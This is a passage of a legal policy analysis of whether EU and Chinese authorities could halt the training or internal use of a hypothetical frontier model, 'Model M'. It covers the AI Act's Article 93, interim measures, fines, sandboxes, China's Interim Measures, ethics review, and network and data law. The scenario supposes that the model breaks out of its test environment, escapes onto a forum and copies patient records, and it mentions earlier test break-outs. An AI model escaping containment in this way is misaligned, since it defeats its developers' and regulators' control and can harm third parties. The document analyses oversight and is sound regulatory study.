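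Even where the statement is correct, readers could wrongly infer that the Commission approves models. M's developer needs no approval and may release M before an evaluation is finished. The Act requires independent checks before release for some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric ones, but not for general-purpose models. The AI Office is now responsible for these checks when the system's provider also built the underlying model.

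### Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure from a provider "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and having a representative in the Union. It can also ask the provider to mitigate a systemic risk, or to restrict the supply of a model on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

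A provider of general-purpose AI models can be fined for failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For most companies, such a request would therefore work much like an order.

The market measures do nothing about training, since a restriction in February could only keep M off the market in October.

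Withdrawal and recall are harder to apply because Article 93 uses both terms for models, while Articles 3(16) and 3(17) define them only for systems. A court would presumably extend the definitions by analogy, so a provider recalling a model would have to close the API and have customers delete their copies. If anyone could download the model, the provider could not ensure that every copy was deleted.

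The definition of recall includes disabling a system's use, which is what an authority would want in June, when M's only users are the developer's staff. The developer is then both a provider and a deployer. However, the definition covers only systems "made available" to deployers, which in the Act means supplied on the Union market.

The Commission can address this because its guidelines treat some internal use as placing a model on the market. If M is on the market because the staff use it, withdrawing M from the market should mean ending that use. This argument is consistent and probably the best basis for an order against internal use of a *model*, but it depends on the guidelines' most contestable example.

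### Whether "mitigation" could include a pause

Mitigation is the only one of the three measures that might apply during training. Article 93 doesn't list the mitigation measures the Commission may request. The recital text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* is also open-ended, since it makes compliance enforceable "inter alia" through requests for appropriate measures. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risks from a model's development, and signatories of the Code of Practice have promised to stop when they find a risk unacceptable. If a careful developer would pause, it seems reasonable that the Commission could ask a careless one to pause too.

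The structure of Article 93 counts against this argument. The article lists the most severe measures in a separate point, and all of them concern the market. It would be strange if the Commission needed that point to keep a model off the market but could stop the model's development as a form of mitigation. One could fairly reply that the point deals with released models and so proves nothing about earlier stages. Even so, an order to pause training would directly contradict the pre-market exemption in Article 2(8).

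The European Union's Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act in 2026 but left Articles 91 to 93 and 101 unchanged. It also added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and its recitals state that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" involved. Because lawmakers protected development even in this case, they probably did not think that the Commission could already halt it.

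The Commission would also need evidence, because it can request mitigation only if its own evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". A bad result in the developer's own test on 1 February would be a strong reason to start an evaluation, but the Office would still have to get access to M and reach its own conclusion.

This could easily take too long. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic needed at least 41 days to answer two rounds of questions. If the Office wrote to M's developer on 15 January, the day after the notice deadline, and the exchange took 41 days, it would end on 25 February. The Office would then have 34 days to evaluate M and request a pause before training ended. It could save time by going straight to an evaluation, but it would then know very little about M at the start.

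Proportionality is another obstacle, because EU law requires an authority to choose the least restrictive measure that works. The break-outs of 2026 happened in tests, so the obvious remedy is to stop the dangerous tests or run M on machines with no internet connection. The Commission could justify a pause in training only if those steps were not enough, for instance if M was gaining abilities faster than the developer could contain them. Even then, a pause until the developer had fixed its security would be much easier to defend than an indefinite stop.

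The developer could challenge the measure in the EU courts, but under the EU treaties a challenge does not automatically suspend a measure, so the developer would have to request a suspension. A final judgment would almost certainly come after 31 March. A developer that obeyed would lose the training time even if it won, while one that refused would finish M and contest the fine afterwards.

The mitigation argument is therefore weak for training. It is stronger for internal use because the pre-market exemption may have ended by then and the Commission could ask for a narrower measure than a halt, such as keeping M away from the company's live code.

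### Urgent interim measures

The European Commission's implementing regulation contains a faster power that the Act does not mention. Article 5(3) of the regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, by decision, before it opens proceedings for a fine. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, and doesn't have to complete an evaluation.

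The regulation gives one example of such a measure, preventing a model from being made available on the market. The word "including" introduces the example, so other measures must be possible, and the wording alone would allow an order to pause training. As written, this is the closest thing in EU law to a power to halt M in February.

There are two reasons to doubt that it would survive in court. First, the Commission still has to show an apparent infringement, and there can be none before release if the Act does not bind M's developer until then. Second, the regulation is an implementing act, which the Commission adopted under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) to arrange the details of evaluations and proceedings. Such an act can't give the Commission powers that Parliament and the Council withheld. The Commission could defend an interim ban on sales, but not one on training, as a quicker version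 of a measure that Article 93 already provides.

A developer that disobeyed an interim measure might not face a fine for doing so, because Article 101 penalises failure to comply with a measure under Article 93 but does not mention interim measures. The Commission would have to fine the developer for the original infringement instead.

### Fines and commitments as pressure

The Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 of the AI Act only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A fine does not itself halt development, but the prospect of one might lead a provider to stop.

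Suppose M's developer has a turnover of €10 billion and pays €2 an hour for each chip. A 30-day pause would leave 100,000 chips idle at a cost of €144 million, before counting any lead lost to competitors. The maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be €300 million. The developer would pause if it expected to pay the full fine. If it saw an even chance of winning in court, its expected fine would be €150 million, about the cost of the pause, and it might well keep going.

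Fines also come late, because the Commission must first send its preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to respond. If it sent the findings on 1 March, that period would end on 22 March at the earliest, nine days before the end of training.

A developer can avoid this by committing to mitigation measures during a structured dialogue with the AI Office. Article 93(3) lets the Commission make those commitments binding and close the matter, and the Commission can reopen the proceedings if the developer later breaks them. A developer might, for example, offer to pause M until outside experts had checked its test environment. Such a commitment is the most realistic way for a pause in training to become legally binding, but it depends on the developer making the offer. Because the developer has agreed, it also avoids most of the dispute about the Commission's powers.

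### Systems built on a provider's own model

The law is considerably stricter for systems. Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from its corporate group. It supervises the company as both provider and deployer, and M's developer is both when it makes a coding assistant for its own engineers. National authorities still supervise some areas, including critical infrastructure and certain systems of banks and police forces. The new powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* (2026).

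The AI Office's powers over AI systems are broader than its powers over models. It can inspect business premises in the Union, copy records and question staff. It can also order access to a system and make a company preserve data. If the company refuses to comply with a decision, the Office can impose penalties for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is about €1.4 million a day. Article 101 provides no daily penalties for models.

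The Office also has the powers of a national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that takes unsafe toys and machines off the market. Under Article 79, if a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights and breaks the Act, such an authority can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company fails to do so, the authority can prohibit the system from being sold *or put into service*.

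Putting into service includes a provider's own use. The Omnibus also lets the Office use Article 16(3) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the general law on market surveillance. The corrective actions listed there include making a product inoperable. In June, therefore, the AI Office could in principle order M's developer to switch off the coding assistant. This would be a full halt order against internal use.

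The Office would have difficulty finding a rule that the assistant breaks, because few of the Act's duties for systems apply to an in-house coding tool. It would have a much better case if the developer used M to rank its employees for promotion, which is a high-risk use. However, the main duties for high-risk systems apply only from 2 December 2027.

The risk may also fall outside Article 79, which covers dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights. An agent that breaks into a company's servers may not directly threaten any of these. If it copied customers' personal data, however, the authority could rely on their right to data protection.

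Even a successful order would apply only to the assistant, not to M itself. The developer could build M into another internal tool or go back to testing it under the pre-market exemption. The AI Office could respond with another order, but it would need a new one each time the developer moved M to a different system.

The AI Office's exclusive role depends on M being a general-purpose model. If M's developer successfully argued that M is not one until release, the assistant would no longer be a system "based on" such a model, and the national authority would take over, with similar powers under Article 79.

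In late 2026, the Commission had not yet adopted rules on limitation periods and access to the case file for these cases. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), dated 19 November, comments on the draft rules. The Office can probably act without them, but their absence gives a company another point to dispute.

### Real-world tests and sandboxes

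The Act does contain powers designed for unreleased systems. Article 60 allows companies to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before release. A company must first submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, as Springlex's *Article 60* sets out. Under *Article 76*, the authority can suspend the test, end it or demand changes if the company doesn't follow the rules. The authority must give its reasons and explain how the company can challenge the decision.

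The authority can use this power before a system is released, but it covers very little of what happens to M. It applies to planned trials of high-risk systems, such as a hiring tool that a company tests on actual applicants. If M's developer ran such a trial in May, the authority could end it, but the engineers would continue using M for everything else. The Omnibus extended real-world testing to more kinds of product, including those under separate sectoral laws, but only for high-risk systems.

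The other power applies in regulatory sandboxes, where a company develops a system under an authority's supervision. Sandboxes are the only place where the Act expressly puts *training* under supervision before release. The amended Article 57 describes a controlled environment for the "development, training, testing and validation" of innovative systems, following a plan that the company and the authority agree on. If a significant risk appears and cannot be effectively mitigated, the authority can temporarily or permanently suspend the testing or the company's participation.

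But joining a sandbox is voluntary. If an authority suspended M's participation in February, the developer could withdraw M and continue training it under the pre-market exemption. The developer would lose the authority's guidance and perhaps some goodwill. Sandboxes mainly serve smaller companies. Member states have until 2 August 2027 to set up at least one, and the AI Office may open its own for systems it supervises, with priority for small and medium-sized firms.

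### Training abroad and the size of the AI Office

Most of the largest training runs take place outside the Union. The Act covers foreign providers, so M's developer could not avoid the Commission's requests by having its headquarters and chips in California. The Commission could write to the developer's representative in the Union, ask for access over the internet and base a fine on the developer's worldwide turnover.

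But the Commission could not enforce a halt on site. Articles 91 and 92 provide no power to inspect a model developer's premises, and the Omnibus allows inspections only for systems and only at premises "located in the Union". Compliance with an EU order to stop a training run in California would depend on the developer's wish to keep selling in Europe. A company with no European customers, staff or output could ignore the order without consequence.

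Physical enforcement would be difficult even for a data centre in Finland. Inspectors may seal premises for as long as an inspection requires, and the national police can help them if the company resists. A seal preserves evidence, but the chips inside would keep running. Using a seal to stop a training run would also abuse a power that lawmakers granted for inspections.

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one person for each of the more than 30 providers that received requests for information in August. The unit could probably evaluate a few models thoroughly, especially with outside experts. It would struggle to follow several training runs at once and to assess new versions quickly enough for an urgent decision.

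Other bodies can help. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. The Omnibus requires the Union to give the AI Office adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their single point of contact, although the deadline was 2 August 2025. It also relays Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. More staff would help with both problems, but would not give the AI Office a power over training that the Act does not provide.

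### The powers applied to Model M

Except where noted, the table covers the case where M's developer already sells an older model in the Union and its staff work there.

| Stage of Model M | Strongest power | Legal basis | Could it halt M? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and laboratory tests, 1 January to 31 March | Questions, access and evaluation, if the Act already covers M | Articles 91 and 92 | No |
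| The same stage, after evidence of serious risk | A request for mitigation or an urgent interim order | Article 93(1)(b); Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation | Very doubtful: the pre-market exemption stands in the way |
| Training in a sandbox, if the developer joins one | Suspension of testing or participation | Article 57 | No: the developer can leave and continue |
| A planned real-world trial of a high-risk system built on M | Suspension or termination of the trial | Articles 60 and 76 | Only the trial |
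| Internal use of the model, from 1 April | A request to mitigate the risk or withdraw M | Article 93(1)(b) and (c) | Arguable, if internal use counts as placing M on the market |
| Internal use of the coding assistant, from 1 April | An order to stop using the assistant | Articles 75a and 79 | Yes for the assistant, but only if it breaks a rule that applies to it |
| Internal use entirely outside the Union, with no output sent there | None | None | No |
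| Public release, from 1 October | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Article 93(1)(c) | It can take M off the EU market, but further training and use abroad can continue |

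## The view that Chinese law gives no power to halt unreleased models

In Europe, an authority that wants to stop the internal use of Model M can argue about "own use" and Recital 97. China's Interim Measures leave much less room for argument because they exclude internal use as well as research and development. If M's developer were a Shanghai company with no earlier products, China's internet regulator, the CAC, would have no power under the Measures over M's training or internal use.

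The text's drafting history and its enforcement articles support this view. It is weaker for a company that runs a public chatbot, because that company is already a provider when it starts training its next model.

### From the April draft to the July text

The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. In the translation by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, Article 2 covers "the research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions" and, separately, services to the public. On that translation, the draft would have covered M's training run and Model P, which its developer trains only for its own research.

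The Chinese sentence can be read as a single condition, so its meaning is probably narrower. *Highlights of the Draft Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Duan, Cai and Zou, 2023), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, renders it as research, development and use "to provide services to the public". Inside Privacy's *China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI* also describes the draft as regulating services for the public. On this reading, the draft never covered P. Whether it covered M was doubtful, because M's developer was building it for the public but did not yet serve anyone.

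The July text added the exclusion to Article 2, which makes it hard to argue that the Measures cover development by implication. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, call it a "significant self-limiting clause". Duan, Cai and Jin write in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* that the CAC and its partner agencies added it in response to public comments. They say it greatly reduces the compliance burden while a company is developing a model, and reassures firms that want to use generative AI for their own office work.

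The penalties also became milder. Where other laws provided no penalty, the draft let the authorities order a company to suspend or terminate its generative AI services and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The final text keeps only the suspension. The fine would hardly have mattered to a company of this size. At €2 an hour per chip, M's training costs €200,000 an hour, so the maximum fine of roughly €12,500 would have paid for less than four minutes of training. Losing the power to terminate services matters more, but that power would not have stopped a training run because it covered only services.

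Other changes made training itself easier. The draft required providers to ensure that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, whereas the final text calls for effective measures to improve those qualities. The draft also gave providers three months to stop a model from repeating prohibited output, for example by retraining it. Duan, Cai and Zou had warned that companies might be unable to trace the source of such output or eliminate it through training, and the final text dropped the deadline.

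Jia and Wang explain the changes as an attempt to "balance development and security" without stifling innovation. They point out that the final text names the law on scientific and technological progress as one of its legal bases, and that six other bodies issued it jointly with the CAC, which had drafted the April version alone. Duan, Cai and Jin add that Chinese companies were struggling to get advanced chips because of American restrictions.

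Premier Li Qiang met the leading internet companies on 12 July, the day before the Measures came out. The meeting and the milder text probably both came from the same wish to support the industry. The meeting can't have caused the changes, because the Measures are dated 10 July. The Cyberspace Administration of China had adopted them internally on 23 May, less than two weeks after the comment period closed, according to the *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023).

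These commentaries discuss content, data and the cost of compliance, not models that escape their test environments. As with the EU exemptions, lawmakers seem to have had other risks in mind when they set the law's scope.

### The remaining duties and when they begin

The table assumes a company that has no other public service.

| Provision | Duty or power | Does it apply before the service opens? |
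|---|---|---|
| Article 7 | Lawful training data and foundation models, respect for intellectual property, a lawful basis for using personal information | No, but it covers earlier training once the service opens |
| Article 17 | Security assessment and algorithm filing for services that can influence or mobilise the public | In practice, yes, shortly before launch |
| Article 19 | Cooperation with inspections of services | No |
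| Article 20 | Technical measures against unlawful services from abroad | No |
| Article 21 | Warnings, public criticism and orders to correct, then suspension of the service | No |

Suppose M's developer trains it on stolen medical records in January. Once the service opens in October, inspectors can require the developer to explain where the data came from, how staff labelled it and how the algorithm works. They can also demand technical and data support, which might include access to the model. If the developer refuses to correct the breach, the inspectors can suspend the service.

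By then the training has been over for six months, and a suspension does not stop the developer's staff from using M. The Measures mention further training only as a remedy and do not provide for an order to train a model less. Article 14, in the text issued by the Chinese central government, requires a provider that finds illegal content to correct the problem through steps such as "model optimization training".

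Articles 4 and 8 also concern development. Article 4 requires effective measures against discrimination in the design of algorithms and the choice of training data, and Article 8 requires clear rules and training for the people who label data. A developer that plans to release a model has good reason to follow all these rules while building it, since bad data is hard to remove from a finished model. The Measures can therefore influence a training run considerably, but they don't give anyone the power to interrupt it.

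Article 20 would be the relevant provision if M's developer were in California and offered M to users in mainland China. Duan, Cai and Jin expect the authorities to use it mainly to block foreign websites and apps. They add that a Chinese company could face penalties under Article 21 if it builds a non-compliant foreign service into its own public product. Neither measure would affect M's training in California.

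### Filing as a gate before launch

The draft expressly required a company to complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing *before* serving the public. Jia and Wang noticed that the final text omits the word "before". The final text also limits the duty to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", roughly those that can influence what many people think or get them to act together. A general chatbot such as M would very probably qualify.

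In practice, filing still works much like permission to launch. According to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a CAC notice of 20 November 2026, a generative AI service files with the CAC, while an application that directly uses a model already on file, for instance through a programming interface, registers with the local cyberspace office. Once online, each application must prominently display the name of the model it uses and a filing or launch number, which a company that skipped the procedure would not have.

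By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 applications had registered. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). A large and growing number of companies are therefore able to complete the process. Companies in Beijing had filed 216 large models by February 2026, and officials there said that the average filing time had fallen to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026).

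At that speed, M's developer would apply around 1 August for a launch on 1 October. The CAC might first hear of M then, four months after training ended. It could keep M from the public by withholding the filing, a power that the AI Office lacks for general-purpose models. But the developer's staff could go on using M, and if M failed its assessment, the developer would probably train it further.

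A developer in a hurry to launch on 1 April, the day after training ends, would have to apply around 1 February, with two months of training left. But a half-trained model would be of limited use for an assessment. If the CAC made clear that it would never accept Model M, the developer would lose most of its commercial reason to continue and might stop. Model P's developer never intends to launch the model, so it would have no reason to apply or to care whether the CAC would accept it.

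### A developer that already serves the public

Most companies that can afford 100,000 chips already have a public product. If M's developer runs an older chatbot in mainland China, the developer is already a provider on 1 January. Article 7 requires providers to carry out pre-training lawfully, and it does not expressly limit this duty to the model behind the current service.

The exclusion in Article 2 may not help such a company either. In China Law Translate's version, it protects organisations that develop and use generative AI but "have not provided" services to the public. The developer has provided such a service, so an official could argue that the Measures apply to everything the company does with generative AI, including M's training.

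However, the Measures apply only to services for the public, and in January M provides none. The translation published under the CAC's name uses "do not provide" instead of "have not provided", which suggests that the test depends on the activity, not the company's history. Duan, Cai and Jin also describe the exclusion in terms of activities that do not serve the public. It would also be odd for the rules on a training run to depend on whether the company sells an unrelated older chatbot. The narrower reading is better, but the broader one is not absurd, and a company might hesitate to dispute it with its regulator.

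Even on the broader reading, the CAC would have only indirect influence over M. It could ask about M's training data and, if it found a breach that the developer refused to correct, try to suspend the older chatbot as a "related" service. A company that depends on its chatbot for revenue might well stop training M to keep the chatbot running. But the breach would have to concern something the Measures regulate, such as stolen data. If a test on 1 February showed that M could break out of its environment, that result alone would not violate any article of the Measures.

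### Who counts as "the public"

The Measures do not define "the public", although when they begin to apply depends on that term. In the easiest case, where only staff use M, the Measures do not cover its work inside the company, even if it designs most of the experiments for Model N.

Services sold to businesses are harder to classify. Access through a programming interface counts as a service, and Duan, Cai and Zou thought that the draft covered providers who reached customers in China indirectly, through another company's product. If a bank builds M into an app for its account holders, M's developer is very probably serving the public. If the bank uses M only to sort its own mail, the bank is exempt, but the developer's position is less clear. Jia and Wang expected the new clause to create business opportunities for services not offered to the public, which suggests that a contract to supply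 M for the bank's internal use falls outside the rules. An interface open to any company looks much more like a public service.

The Measures don't mention closed trials either. Suppose the developer gives M to 500 invited testers in July, under a confidentiality agreement. The testers are outsiders, but a small, fixed group is not the public in any ordinary sense. A trial with a waiting list that anyone in mainland China can join would be harder to defend as private, even if the company admits people slowly.

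The Measures do not cover services offered only to users abroad, since Article 2 refers to the mainland public. A Shanghai developer could therefore sell M in Singapore from June without a filing under the Measures. A service is still covered if the model runs on the customer's own device. The filings that the CAC announced for September and October 2026 include three generative AI services that run on phones.

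If M escaped from a test on 10 February and began posting on a mainland forum, it would not become a public service, because the developer would not have offered anything to the forum's users. Barry Scannell similarly argues that an escaped agent has not been put into service under EU law. Under a broad definition of "the public", the Measures could start to apply to M in July, when the first outside testers get access, rather than in October, but they could not apply as early as the training run.

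### Newer rules with the same limit

The CAC's notice of November 2026 still cites the Interim Measures as the basis for filing. The other Chinese rules on AI services have a similar scope. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of those rules, says the 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms apply to companies that use such algorithms to send information to users. The 2023 provisions on "deep synthesis", which covers generated text, voices and images, also apply to companies that supply the technology for such services. They make more companies responsible but still presuppose a service.

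More recent measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026, regulate AI companions and similar services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Article 2, as translated into Japanese in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), again covers services offered to the public in China. The measures therefore seem not to cover a company that tests such a companion only on its own staff.

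A larger change may come from the revision of China's general rules for internet services, which date from 2000. On 3 July 2026, the CAC (国家互联网信息办公室, 2026) published a new draft, open for comment until 2 August. MLex's *China seeks to rewrite internet rulebook, expand AI and platform oversight* (2026) describes it as a sweeping rewrite that would significantly expand oversight of AI.

The draft has 94 articles and a new section on AI, which includes stronger responses to "larger" safety risks, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026). That phrase could support firmer action against a dangerous model, but the section concerns the use of AI to provide internet information services. Article 2 limits the whole regulation to such services and their supervision, so M would still be outside it in February.

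Chinese regulators do use their powers over released products. 植德律师事務所's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that by July 2026 they had acted against more than 14,000 AI products in a national campaign against abuses of AI. Regulators may eventually get rules for earlier stages too. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that China is preparing safety standards that run from development to deployment, but gives no timetable.

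## The view that China could halt training by other means

The research exclusion in the Interim Measures applies only to those Measures. China also has laws on research ethics, computer networks, data and national security, and most of them apply whether or not a company offers anything to the public. Officials can also put pressure on a technology company even when no specific rule authorizes it. So the authorities may still be able to stop a Shanghai developer that is training Model M in February, even though the CAC's rules on chatbots don't apply yet.

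Several of these laws clearly cover a training run, but they provide only uneven powers to stop one, and none lists a model's dangerous capabilities as grounds for doing so.

| Route | Does it cover M's training? | Who decides | Can it stop the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ethics rules | Yes, if the research carries ethical risks | The company's own committee, plus government-appointed experts for listed research | The committee can suspend it, and the experts can refuse approval |
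| Cybersecurity Law | Yes, as the operation of a network | Provincial or national departments | Not expressly, but they can tell the company to remove a risk |
| Data Security Law | Yes, as data handling | The department in charge of the sector | Yes, for serious or uncorrected failures to protect data |
| National Security Law | Possibly, as a "major" activity | Central departments, or the State Council or legislature in an emergency | In an emergency, very probably; otherwise only through another law |
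| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Yes, as guidance | Nobody | No |

### Ethics review

China's general rules on research ethics have applied since 1 December 2023. They cover research and technology development that may pose ethical risks to health, the environment or public order, among other things, according to *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A company whose AI research touches on sensitive areas must have an ethics committee of at least seven members, including some from outside the company. The committee approves projects before they begin, reviews them afterwards and can suspend or terminate them.

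The government then wrote separate rules for AI. According to the summary that accompanies CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, the 2025 draft required committees to confirm that a technology did not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments adopted the final version on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*. The ministry announced it on 3 April, and it took effect when issued.

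Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation of the final rules. They apply to AI "scientific research, technological development, and other activities" in China that may pose ethical risks. Before starting, the project leader must submit a plan that describes the algorithms, data sources, testing methods and emergency response. Reviewers must consider, among other things, whether users can control the model and intervene when it is running, and whether it can cope with extreme situations. A committee would struggle to find that a model meets these criteria if it breaks out of its tests.

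Some research also needs approval from experts whom the government appoints. The list has three entries:

- systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion, mobilise society or shape social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that involve safety or health risks

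M, a general chatbot, would probably fall under the second entry. The research-only Model P might too, because the entry depends on what a model can do, not on whether anyone releases it. The ethics rules can therefore apply to the kind of model that the Interim Measures exclude.

The company's committee and the experts normally have 30 days each for their reviews. If both use the full 30 days, M's developer must apply by 2 November to start training on 1 January, and the provincial government will learn about M in early December. At least two-thirds of the experts must approve, and the committee then makes the final decision based on their opinion. A company that conducts listed research without passing both reviews breaks the rules. The state can therefore refuse permission for a training run before it starts, which no EU authority can do.

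After that the state's control is much weaker. Suppose the 1 February test shows that M can break out. The project leader must promptly report the change in risk to the committee, which can suspend the training that day. But the company appoints and pays the committee, though the rules require the company to let it work independently. A company without an adequate committee must use an outside review centre supervised by local or national authorities. But a developer rich enough to train M would certainly have its own committee.

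A major change in risk also requires a new review and a new application to the experts. If each stage again takes 30 days, the process ends on 2 April, two days after M's training ends. The rules don't require the company to stop in the meantime unless the committee suspends the work. An emergency procedure generally takes no more than 72 hours, but it is meant for situations such as public emergencies, when research is urgently needed.

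Routine checks would also come too late. Follow-up reviews of listed research take place about every six months, and M's training lasts three months. Geopolitechs compares the system to the continuing regulation of drugs and medical research. That comparison fits the approval stage well, but is less apt for a project that can start and finish between two checks.

M's developer might also avoid expert review. Under Article 26 of the AI rules, this review may be unnecessary if the activity is already subject to filing or approval under the rules for generative AI and that process includes ethical requirements. M will need a filing before its release, so its developer could argue that the exception applies. The government would then first see M the following August instead of in December. P's developer could not use this argument, because it will never file P. A model that stays in the laboratory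 could therefore face an earlier government review than one meant for the public. The drafters probably did not intend this, and an official could answer that the exception covers only the stage that the filing controls.

The rules also leave companies some choice about what counts as a project. A company might seek approval once for a broad research programme and then train several models under it. Going beyond the approved scope is a violation, but if the plan is vague, little will clearly fall outside it.

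The AI rules refer to other laws for penalties, including those on cybersecurity and data. The rules themselves give no ministry the power to order a halt to an approved training run. Companies are primarily responsible for investigating violations by their own staff, although a higher authority takes over when the company itself is under suspicion.

The system is still new. In May 2026 the ministry launched a pilot programme in regions that host national AI innovation zones, to work out how reviews should operate in practice. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) links the programme to risks such as algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI. These risks are very different from that of a model escaping its test environment, and a committee focused on them might not consider halting M.

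### Network and data law

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and includes a new provision on AI. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes the provision as embedding AI in a fundamental national security law. In the provision, as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), the state promises to support AI research and the construction of computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision, but the provision gives officials no power over developers.

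The law's older, more general provisions matter more for M. They define a network as almost any system of computers that stores or processes information, and an operator as whoever owns or manages it. So from the first day of training, M's 100,000 chips are a network and its developer is the operator.

Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law lets departments at provincial level or above summon the head of an operator when its network "poses relatively significant security risks" or when an incident has occurred. The operator must then do what the department requires to remove the danger. Officials who learned of the 1 February test could use this article without waiting for M to escape. The article doesn't list the measures they may require, so they could ask for a pause in training. Unlike the AI Act, the Cybersecurity Law has no exemption for development that would prevent this.

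If the developer refused, however, officials would have little to threaten it with under this law. The main penalty provision covers failures to protect a network or handle an incident, not disobedience after a summons. Even if officials could show such a failure, the maximum fine for most operators is 2 million yuan, and it applies only after grave consequences such as a large data leak, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2026). That would pay for about 75 minutes of M's training. The law also lets officials suspend a business or revoke its licence, but only for particular breaches, none of which covers developing a dangerous model. These breaches include selling uncertified security equipment, failing to check users' identities and failing to remove prohibited content.

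The police would get involved if a model actually escaped. Article 29 prohibits anyone from illegally entering other people's networks, and the police can fine a company up to 1 million yuan and detain those directly responsible for up to 15 days. The article seems to be aimed at human hackers, so it isn't clear that it covers a company whose model got out by accident. Detaining M's chief engineer would disrupt the project, but the chips could keep running.

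The State Council, China's cabinet, can also approve temporary limits on network communications in a region to protect national security or public order. Such limits might contain an escaped copy of M, but they would not stop the training, which can continue in a data centre with no outside connection.

The Data Security Law includes a suspension power. It defines data handling to include collecting, storing, using and processing data, according to *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), a translation by DigiChina, a Stanford University project. Training a model involves all four. If M's developer used stolen medical records, the law would therefore apply in January, nine months before the Interim Measures would.

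A company that handles data must have a security system for the whole process, watch for risks and fix weaknesses immediately. If it fails to do this and refuses to correct the failure, or if the failure has serious consequences such as a large leak, the department in charge may order it to "suspend relevant operations". If the failure concerned M's training data, those operations would naturally include the training run. This power is the clearest legal basis in China for ordering a company to stop training.

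But the authorities can issue the order only in response to a failure to protect data. The 1 February test exposes nobody's data if it takes place on closed machines, however alarming the result. If M escaped on 10 February and copied a hospital's patient records, the authorities would have a much better case. Even then, the developer could argue that the hospital was responsible for the leak, or fix the weakness quickly and continue training.

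Two other articles are broader. One allows officials to call in a company whose data handling involves "relatively major risks" and require it to remove them. The other provides for national security reviews of data handling activities that "affect or may affect national security" and makes the resulting decisions final, so M's developer presumably couldn't contest one in court. The article doesn't specify what a review may order, and a pause in training seems possible. But it would still be a review of how the company handles data, so officials would have to explain how M's ability to break into networks is relevant to data handling.

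### National security powers

The 2015 National Security Law has the widest wording. In DigiChina's translation, *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), it provides for reviews of foreign investment, core technologies, network products, construction projects and "other major affairs and activities" that may affect national security. A training run of M's size could be a major activity, and the data centre might count as a construction project. Companies must also cooperate with security measures that the authorities adopt.

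The National Security Law is worded broadly enough to cover nearly everything, but it sets out few procedures. Under Article 60, central departments carry out reviews according to other laws and regulations, where one would expect to find deadlines, grounds and possible orders. M's developer might receive a demand that cites the National Security Law alone, and refusing it would be unwise. But the law's text provides a basis for creating a review of large training runs more than it establishes one.

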